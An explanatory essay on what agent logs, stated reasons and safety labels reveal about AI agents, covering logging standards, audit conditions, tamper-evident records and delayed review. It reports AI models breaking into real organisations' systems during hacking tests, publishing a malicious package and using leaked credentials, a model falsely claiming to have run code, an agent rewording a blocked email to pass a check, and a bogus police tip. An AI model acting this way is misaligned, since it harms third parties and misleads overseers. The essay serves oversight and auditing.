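# What Logs and Safety Labels Can and Cannot Show About AI Agents

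## What is transparency about an AI agent, and what is it meant to achieve?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, without a person approving each step. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Transparency about an agent means information that lets people see what it did, why it did it, or how it is likely to behave. Regulators, buyers and the companies that deploy agents rely on this information, largely because nobody watches most of the work as it happens.

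Suppose someone types, "Book me a trip to Lisbon for the second weekend in March, under €600." A chatbot would reply with suggestions, but an agent would search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the passenger form, pay with a stored card and email the confirmation. The model only turns text into more text, so it relies on the harness, the software that gives it tools, permissions and memory, and that records what happens. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs (flight search, Lisbon, 12 March), and the harness runs the search and returns the results as text. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

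A run is one attempt at the whole task, from the instruction to the last action. The log is the record of events in the run: the tool calls, their inputs and results, and any approvals. A transcript is a log that also includes the text the model read and wrote.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight parts, two of which are easy to confuse. The sandbox sets hard limits on which sites and files the agent can reach, while the permission model determines which actions need the user's approval. An agent confined to three travel sites can still buy a non-refundable ticket without the user's approval. Record-keeping falls under a different part. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists an auditable record as an optional component, so a working agent may leave no record to inspect.

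*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness". This matters for disclosure because the same model behaves differently in different harnesses, so a safety claim that names only the model leaves out a good part of what produced the result. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. With so few successes, the exact ratio means little. They also cite preliminary OpenAI experiments in which its models' tendency to break into computer systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the harness and instructions of a released product.

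Agents are already common in some kinds of work and still rare in others. OpenAI's Codex, which began as a coding agent, passed 20 million weekly users in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than a tenth of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes close watching even harder. More than 3 million people a week were giving instructions to Meta's personal agent, Muse, within weeks of its launch, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Agents are less common in shopping. Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, reported in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agents' orders in the week of Black Friday were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but agents still placed only about one in 6,150 orders on Black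 Friday itself, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026).

### Why the same request can lead to different actions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

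Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example with four tokens scoring 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token's probability is 0.637 at a temperature of 1, 0.869 at 0.5 and 0.453 at 2. The software then draws a pseudo-random number to pick the token, so at a temperature of 1 it picks one of the other three more than a third of the time.

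A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent the token may be part of a tool call. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that might look up an order in one run and hand the customer over to a human in the next. The two runs then get different results back, and every later step builds on different text. If the Lisbon agent searches for the cheapest flights in one run and for direct flights in another, it may never see the same options in both runs.

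A model's answers can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

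This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This changes the tokens' scores very slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick the other one. So one user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

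Providers could adopt this fix, but it is slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of eleven required repeatable output, the whole server's speed fell by 56%. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces other differences in output to servers reusing stored calculations, and these occur even when each request runs alone.

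For agents, the closest thing to a successor of the Feynman test is much larger. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a single set-up, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The strongest model tested was more consistent, solving 63.5% on a single attempt and 49.1% all five times, and today's leading models may well be more consistent still. However, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) still warns that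 its agents may solve or fail a given task by chance.

The details tend to vary when an agent repeats a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repeats and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. The score for inputs dropped to 0.52 when the requests were deliberately vague. Most of the variation in inputs was harmless, such as a differently worded search, and did not predict failure, but a changed sequence of tools did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. If the pattern holds, the Lisbon agent will search, compare and book in much the same order each time, but its choice of hotel will vary more.

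Yagubyan's simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, but real tools don't, because fares change and rooms sell out. The provider may also update the model between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run is repeatable in principle if someone keeps the same model, full input, random numbers, numerical conditions and tool results. A traveller with a wrong booking can control almost none of these. Typing the request again produces a new run, which may go fine, and the traveller learns very little from it about the one that went wrong. To find out what happened in the original run, somebody needs information recorded at the time.

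### Four kinds of transparency

People use the word "transparency" for at least four kinds of information about agents, with different authors and readers.

| | Who writes it | Who mostly reads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The harness, automatically | The deployer's staff, sometimes the user, investigators after an incident | One past run |
| Stated reasons | The model, as text during or after the run | Users, the deployer's staff, monitoring software | One past run |
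| Labels and grades | The developer for most labels; the developer or an outside tester for grades | Buyers and regulators | A product's usual practice, or its results over many past test runs |
| Published policies | The developer or deployer | Regulators, business customers, journalists | Future runs, as a promise |

Who holds a log matters as much as who writes it. Chan observes in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, tends to have access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The hotel in Lisbon sees only the messages it exchanges with the agent. If the traveller runs the agent on a home computer, there may be no company with a record.

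An agent generates its stated reasons through the same token-by-token process as its tool calls, not as a separate explanation of the log. A repeat run can therefore produce a different reason along with a different action. It is also disputed whether the stated reason is what caused the action.

Labels and grades describe a product, or one configuration of it, but don't show what happened in any particular booking. A privacy label summarizes what data the product collects and shares. A safety grade summarizes past tests. Buyers use it to predict how the agent will behave, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on how often the agent fails and how closely the tests resemble its real use. Often little information is available. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related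 entries. Only four of the agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

A published policy such as "the agent will always ask before paying" is the only one of the four that commits a company to anything. But it is of no use without the others, because checking it means looking for the approvals in the logs of particular runs.

### Visibility and accountability

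People usually hope that disclosure will keep agents, and the companies behind them, in check. They are hoping for accountability, which is different from visibility. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

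Scholars disagree about that last condition, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens insists on it because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from what he calls the "non-committal provision of information". The sanction need not be imposed, and it can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a company can publish a great deal that no particular body has the job of examining. Chan writes that for agents, too, "information is insufficient for reducing risks" unless someone has a process for acting on it.

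The actors in Bovens's scheme are people and organisations. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so the actor has to be the developer, the deployer or the user, and somebody must first connect the agent's action to one of them. Suppose the Lisbon agent pays for a non-refundable flight on the wrong weekend. Even if the log records the purchase to the second, nobody is accountable unless the traveller or an investigator can get the log, a body such as a consumer regulator or a court can ask the travel company why its agent paid without approval, and the company stands to lose something if its answer is poor.

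Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from a similar case, in which a company's agent sends an email that discloses private information. They ask what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible, and they argue that these questions can't be answered with confidence for most agent systems in use. They say these systems lack auditability, which means producing and preserving enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check the system's conduct. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without it. This seems right, but they define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Bovens's definition also includes possible consequences, which may not follow if an auditor can name the responsible company but has no power to act against it.

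Several conditions must be met before anyone can be held to account for an agent's action. The action has to leave a record, and someone has to read it while it still matters. That reader has to be able to work out what happened, perhaps also why, and trace it to an organisation that must answer to a body with some power over it. When a human travel agent books the wrong weekend, people can fill gaps in this process by asking the agent or a colleague who was there. An AI agent may have worked with nobody present, and asking it to do the job again may produce a different result. Which of these conditions can still be met when a system acts alone and varies from run to run?

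## What does an agent's log record, and what does it leave out?

Suppose the Lisbon agent pays for a flight at 14:04. If the harness keeps a detailed log, the payment leaves an entry along these lines:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December, 14:04:07 | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent and model version | Trip agent 2.3, with the exact name of the model | Which product acted, and in which version |
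| Tool | Card payment | What kind of action it was |
| Arguments | €580, flight to Lisbon on 12 March, card ending 4417 | What exactly the agent asked for |
| Result | "Accepted, reference 88213" | What came back |
| Permission | Payments up to €600 allowed, with approval | What the harness's rules allowed |
| Approval | User, 14:03:51 | Whether a person agreed |

A permission is a standing rule in the harness, while an approval is one person's agreement to one action. An approval is better evidence if the log entry also shows what the person saw. Someone who clicked "yes" to "Complete booking?" may not have known that the fare was non-refundable.

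### What the standards ask for

Few rules yet specify which of these fields a harness must keep. The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of a tool call to include the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. It recommends including the tool's name. Arguments and results are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless a developer turns them on. The list has no field for permission or approval.

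A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, includes fields for the agent's name and version, to be filled in when available. It also has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that generated the response, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can refer to a particular dated version. With both names, an investigator can check whether the model changed between two runs.

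By default, these conventions leave out the instructions and messages too. OpenTelemetry explains that the text is often large, costs money to store, and may contain private information. For live products with a lot of data or sensitive data, it suggests keeping the text in a separate store with tighter access and putting a reference to it in the log. The reference helps an investigator only if the separate store still has the text.

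So a harness could follow the conventions and still record only the time of the payment above, the tool's name and the absence of an error. The traveller could use that record to show that the agent used the payment tool, but not how much it paid or for which flight. Nobody could repeat the run from that record either.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that they still had no official release on 21 August. Developers can add their own approval field in the meantime, but another company's software may not recognize it.

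ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is closer to completion. It describes which logging capabilities a system should have and how to structure the records. The draft went out for comment in Europe in November 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's listing, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives June 2027 as the publication date. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the text had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. A European draft standard, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act.

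Both documents deal with AI systems in general. VDE, a German technical association, explains that EN 18229-1 distinguishes changes inside a system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. It isn't obvious how much this will require a company to record about an agent's purchase.

### Five conditions for an audit

A list of fields doesn't tell a company whether its log is good enough. Nian and colleagues, whose work on auditability came up earlier, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and work backwards to what the evidence must contain. They arrive at five conditions:

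| Condition | What the auditor must establish | How a log can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | It records a database call without the query or the data returned |
| Coverage of the whole run | The context in which the agent did it | It omits retries, blocked attempts or approvals |
| Checkable policies | Whether the action broke a rule | It lacks a field that the rule depends on |
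| Attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that made a call but not the one that ordered it |
| Integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Someone can edit entries without leaving a trace |

They argue that a log can meet any four of these and still fail the fifth, though they do not formally prove that five are enough.

They use two measures for recoverable actions. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. Suppose that reconstructing the Lisbon payment takes five fields (tool, amount, flight, card and result) and the log keeps only the tool. Coverage for that action is 100%, but fidelity is 20%. A company that says it logs every action may be describing only its coverage.

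The second condition concerns the whole run. Nian and colleagues illustrate it with the company agent that sends an email containing private information. The log shows only that the agent queried the customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and that the agent then changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the new version. From this log, an auditor can't tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent reworded a message to get it past a safeguard. The auditor also can't ask whether the person who approved the second version knew about the first.

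If the query, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending each count as one phase, the log covers two of the four phases. Someone who has only the log can't tell that any are missing, because a phase that never happened looks the same as one the harness failed to record. The paper suggests that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might solve this problem, but treats it as open.

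### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Someone checking a log against a rule such as "the agent must have approval before it emails customer data" can reach one of three conclusions: the agent complied, it didn't, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third outcome as $\bot$ and state a simple proposition about it.

Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check a rule $\pi$, and let $\widehat{F}_\pi(\mathcal{L})$ be all the fields that the log $\mathcal{L}$ preserves about the steps that bear on the rule. Checking the rule requires

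$$F_\pi \subseteq \widehat{F}_\pi(\mathcal{L}).$$

If one necessary field is missing from all of those steps, the condition fails and $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$, no matter how many entries the log has. For example, we can't use a log without an approval field to determine whether the agent followed the approval rule.

Suppose the company in the email example requires approval before an agent sends customer data and forbids an agent to resubmit a message that a policy check has blocked. The agent obeyed the first rule and probably broke the second, but the company can't use the log to detect the possible violation or to prove that a person approved the email.

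If the harness always records approvals, an empty approval field in the entry for this email is evidence that nobody approved it. But if the harness never records approvals, their absence from the log isn't evidence either way. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no approval field, which makes it hard to check a policy such as "the agent will always ask before paying".

The proposition is slightly too strict. Suppose a rule requires payments to be under €600 and to have the user's approval. A log that shows a €700 payment proves a violation even if it has no approval field, but the proposition would make the rule undecidable because that field is missing. An auditor can avoid this problem by splitting the rule into one about the amount and one about approval. The broader point still holds, because a log can't show that a payment complied with the full rule unless it records approvals.

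The proposition also covers only rules that a computer can check from the fields, which the paper calls structural policies. "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" isn't one of these, because somebody has to judge what the text reveals. The recipient's complaint in the email example is about this kind of disclosure, so even with a complete log, a person would have to read the email and decide.

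### Evidence that logs fall short, and that better ones are affordable

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools they built. To see how well prepared existing systems are, they used Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for known kinds of security flaw without running the code. It reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was a tool that accepted input from the model without checking it.

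An insecure system may well produce untrustworthy logs, but the scan didn't examine any. Its findings are a program's warnings rather than confirmed flaws, and only 134 fell into the highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, the scanner marked 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. That rate may not apply to the other six projects, but it makes the paper's description of the 617 findings as a conservative lower bound hard to accept. The scan also left out commercial agents, whose internal records might be better or worse.

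The evidence on delay is more convincing. Aegis, another of the group's systems, intercepts and inspects each tool call before it runs. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a tamper-evident record of the decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the difference.

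Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but the researchers had picked those attacks, so the result doesn't show how it would do against someone trying to get past it. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If such errors were independent, an agent making 100 harmless calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one needless interruption. These interruptions might bother a company more than the delay. The records usually identify only the agent that made the call, not the chain of requests behind it.

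*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) also reports a short delay for PunkGo, a program that keeps tamper-evident records of agents on a user's own computer. The median was under 1.3 milliseconds per action. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither suggests that the delay is a good reason to go without such records.

The last set of results concerns what an auditor could recover if the logs were gone. The researchers slightly adjusted how each agent in a group chose its words, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, this linked between 82% and 87% of the tokens in the final text to the agent that wrote them. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, that share fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods reached 4.2% at most, but even 24.5% would be a poor basis for blaming anyone.

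"Recovery" overstates what this method does, because someone has to build the pattern into the agents before anything goes wrong. The method also recovers only the authorship of text, so it can't show other things an auditor needs to know, such as whether a person approved a payment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't completely audited any one system, so we don't yet know how well the pieces work together.

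### Records that reveal tampering

The company that runs an agent usually keeps its log, and may have the most to lose from what the log contains. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels. The lowest is an ordinary database, where someone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The next is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. The storage system has to enforce this restriction, and the entries themselves wouldn't reveal a change.

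A hash-chained log does better. A hash function turns a piece of text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each entry's fingerprint covers both its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the two pieces of text go in together. Suppose the user approved up to €600 and the agent paid €780. With invented fingerprints cut to four characters, the log might be:

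| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, search for flights to Lisbon | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, user approves up to €600 | 7c1e | b240 |
| 3 | 14:04, pay €780 | b240 | 19fa |

An employee who wants to hide the overspending changes the €600 in entry 2 to €800. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now, say, e83d, but entry 3 still contains b240, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. If the employee deleted entry 2 instead, entry 3 would contain a fingerprint that matches no entry.

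The employee can get around this by recalculating the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3 after making the change, which produces a new chain with no mismatches. The employee can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. Catching either trick requires a copy of the last fingerprint, 19fa, kept by someone outside the company.

Digital signatures, the top level in the ranking, add a secret key that is needed to sign each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee can't forge a signed entry without the secret key, but if the company holds that key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues write that signatures let outsiders verify a record without relying on the original system. That seems right only if the key or an earlier copy of the fingerprints is out of the company's reach.

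PunkGo has the same weakness. It arranges its fingerprints in a tree, combining them in pairs until one remains at the top, so that a user can prove an entry is in the log without handing over the rest. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof is 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The agent can't alter its own history through the program, but Zhang says that someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. On a home computer, the user has that control. The traveller could therefore trust the log, but an airline in a dispute with the traveller would have reason to doubt it unless an outsider held a copy of the top fingerprint. Zhang leaves this kind of outside check, and special hardware to protect the program from the computer's owner, to future work.

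None of these methods can recover events that the harness never recorded. Suppose the company in the email example chains and signs its two entries, the query and the email that the agent sent. Every fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, but the blocked attempt and the approval are still missing. The check proves that nobody has changed the two entries since the harness signed them, but it doesn't prove that the record is complete. Signing a log later protects it from that day on but can't rule out earlier changes.

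### The harness's record and the agent's own account

Many agents finish a run with a short report, such as "I booked your flight and emailed you the confirmation." People often read this report instead of the log because it is easier to follow. But the harness writes a log entry when it runs a tool, while the model writes the report, and nothing guarantees that the report matches the tool calls.

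In April 2025, *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, by the research lab Transluce, reported that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python programs when it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer. A record of its tool calls would have exposed the false claims, because it would have contained no call to run code. The case shows why an agent's report shouldn't count as evidence that an action took place, though the model is now old and one case can't establish how often current agents make false reports.

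The "result" field in a harness record contains what the tool returned, which may not match what happened. For example, a mail server can accept a message and then fail to deliver it. The record may also omit the details of a complicated action. If an agent runs a program it wrote to contact 500 websites, the log may show only one tool call.

The computer's operating system can keep a much more detailed record, down to individual file operations. But Zhang points out that such records can't connect these events to the agent's actions as a user would understand them. An investigator may need both the system's records and the agent's log, and a way to match them. Even then, the records would show what the agent did, but not whether its stated reasoning explains why.

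### Gaps between agents and between organisations

A report can end up inside a log when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the Lisbon agent passes the hotel search to a second agent, which replies, "I compared twelve hotels and the Miramar was cheapest." The first agent's harness records that sentence as the result of a tool call. That entry accurately records what the second agent wrote, but someone would need the second agent's own log to check whether it compared twelve hotels.

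A log can also leave out what led to an action. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third-party skill (a ready-made add-on) to request data from an outside service. The service returns sensitive information. The log shows the second agent's request, but not that the first agent began the task or how the skill was chosen. An investigator would blame the second agent because it is the only one in the record. Aegis's records also don't cover the full chain of delegation.

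When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation may hold only part of the record. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, have begun to discuss this problem. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on it. The proposal argues that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of an agent's activity but offer no shared way to connect what the user wanted, who delegated what to whom, which permissions applied and what finally happened.

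The IETF declined Kühlewind's request in July but held a session on the subject at its later meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). This was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to discuss whether and how to take up a topic, so a finished standard is probably some way off. One early proposal, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is an individual draft that would link the separate records into one verifiable trail, from the user's original intention to the final action.

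Joining the logs wouldn't be enough if none of them recorded the limits on the agent's authority. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), another individual draft, explains that today's permission systems assume a single organisation and only a few steps of delegation. They don't adequately express or verify authority that agents pass along a chain.

Recording everything in one place could also compromise privacy. Flanagan warns that shared identifiers could let different services piece together a person's activities, and that an agent's instructions may reveal more than its actions do. For example, the instructions for booking a flight might mention that the passenger is secretly going to a job interview, which the airline doesn't need to know.

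In the Lisbon booking, the traveller's harness might record the €600 limit and a request to a travel company's agent. The travel company might record that request and a booking with the hotel, and the hotel might record a valid card payment for €700. Each log could be accurate, properly signed and a complete record of that party's part in the booking. But if the traveller's agent never passed on the limit, neither the travel company nor the hotel has a record that the payment exceeded it. Without a shared reference number, the traveller may also struggle to show that the three logs concern the same booking.

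## Who reads the logs, and how soon?

A company can keep complete logs and still not know for months what its agents have done. Starting in January 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during safety tests. The transcripts recorded the break-ins in detail, but nobody at Anthropic noticed until late July.

All the tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, which measure how good a model is at hacking. The model has to attack a fictional organisation and find a piece of text hidden on one of its machines. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the connection was open.

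Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents that Anthropic found. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one in its evaluation, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped after it concluded that the company was real.

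The fourth incident was the oldest. It happened in January, but Anthropic did not disclose it until September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. In the same run, it also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Anyone watching live would have seen the failed attempts to stop.

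### From the break-ins to the first reader

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The Opus 4.6 incident |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review 141,006 test runs and stops its cybersecurity tests |
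| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to contact the three organisations, reaching two |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident and the results of a much wider search |

Once the review began, it took about a day to find the first three incidents. Almost all of the delay came before anyone looked, about three months for the earliest of the three and seven for the January case. Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, not because of an internal alarm, so without that disclosure the delay might have been much longer.

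Other organisations also had evidence. Irregular had built the test environment, and Anthropic writes that either it or Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left behind, so the affected company's user list may have held traces of earlier break-ins.

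PyPI reacted fastest. Its automatic security checks removed the malicious package within about an hour. But a registry can remove a bad package without knowing who made it, and the removal didn't alert Anthropic.

Anthropic explained part of its delay in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works reasonably well for finding common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If the sample was 1% of transcripts (an invented figure), an incident confined to one run would have had a 1% chance of being in it. The chance that the sample contained at least one of the seven runs from the four incidents would have been only about 7%.

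Some transcripts needed to be read sooner than others. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 actions and published the package at around action 1,400 of 1,881. If the actions were evenly spaced, that left 7 to 24 hours to step in, so a check every few hours would have been enough. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 found the real company at about action 1,816 of 2,074 and had downloaded all its users' email addresses by action 1,861. On the same assumption, those two points were 13 to 44 minutes apart.

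### A search of 481 million transcripts

The July review missed the January incident because it left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent to do the searching, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator. Readers couldn't tell from the figure of 141,006 runs how many relevant runs were missing. The hurry also affected the review's conclusions, and Anthropic later withdrew part of the July report's explanation of why the models acted as they did.

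Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that had worked under other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first scan therefore passed on

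$$\frac{9.2 \text{ million}}{481 \text{ million}} \approx 1.9\%$$

of the transcripts, or about one in 52. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. Counting one transcript per run, about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts contained a serious incident.

Calling all the others false alarms would be misleading. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, and many of the 9.2 million transcripts presumably contained them, because a web address can turn up in ordinary programming work. The scan may have been quite accurate at detecting possible internet access, even though almost none of the transcripts it flagged involved a break-in. It was meant to reduce the number of transcripts left to check, with little effort and without losing the cases that mattered. A low success rate is acceptable for that purpose as long as the next stage also takes little effort.

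If people did the second stage at five minutes per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take about 767,000 hours, or some 380 years of full-time work, and a 30-hour run would take far longer than five minutes to read. If a model did it for five cents per transcript (again an invented figure), it would cost $460,000. Giving all 481 million transcripts to the model would cost about $24 million, which is why the crude first scan is useful.

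The model makes mistakes as well. Let $s$ be the share of the seven real cases that the second stage catches, and $f$ the share of harmless transcripts that it wrongly reports. The share of its reports that are real is then about

$$\frac{7s}{7s + 9{,}200{,}000\,f}.$$

Suppose the reviewer catches all seven and wrongly reports only one harmless transcript in 1,000. Because real cases are so rare, people would still have about 9,200 reports to check, of which only seven would be real. If the reviewer wrongly reported one harmless transcript in 100,000, there would be 92 false reports, and about 7% of all reports would be real.

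It is harder to tell how many incidents the search missed. It found all four known ones, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also designed the search after finding those four, so they were a fairly easy test. The result is good evidence that the transcripts didn't contain a large number of similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that they didn't contain a fifth.

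### The false tip in Philadelphia

The search was for serious incidents, so its result doesn't rule out milder ones. A month later, Anthropic reported some milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In tests and internal use, Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on the data and pages it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

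The best-known case happened on 18 July, five days before the review of the hacking tests began. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

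The police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also made it unlikely that anyone would look at the tip and ask where it came from. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained they had heard nothing for months.

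Finding and reporting the tip took 81 days. Once Anthropic had found the July incidents, it took three days to contact the organisations involved. The tip did little damage, but if it had reached a detective and named an innocent person, 81 days would have been far too long.

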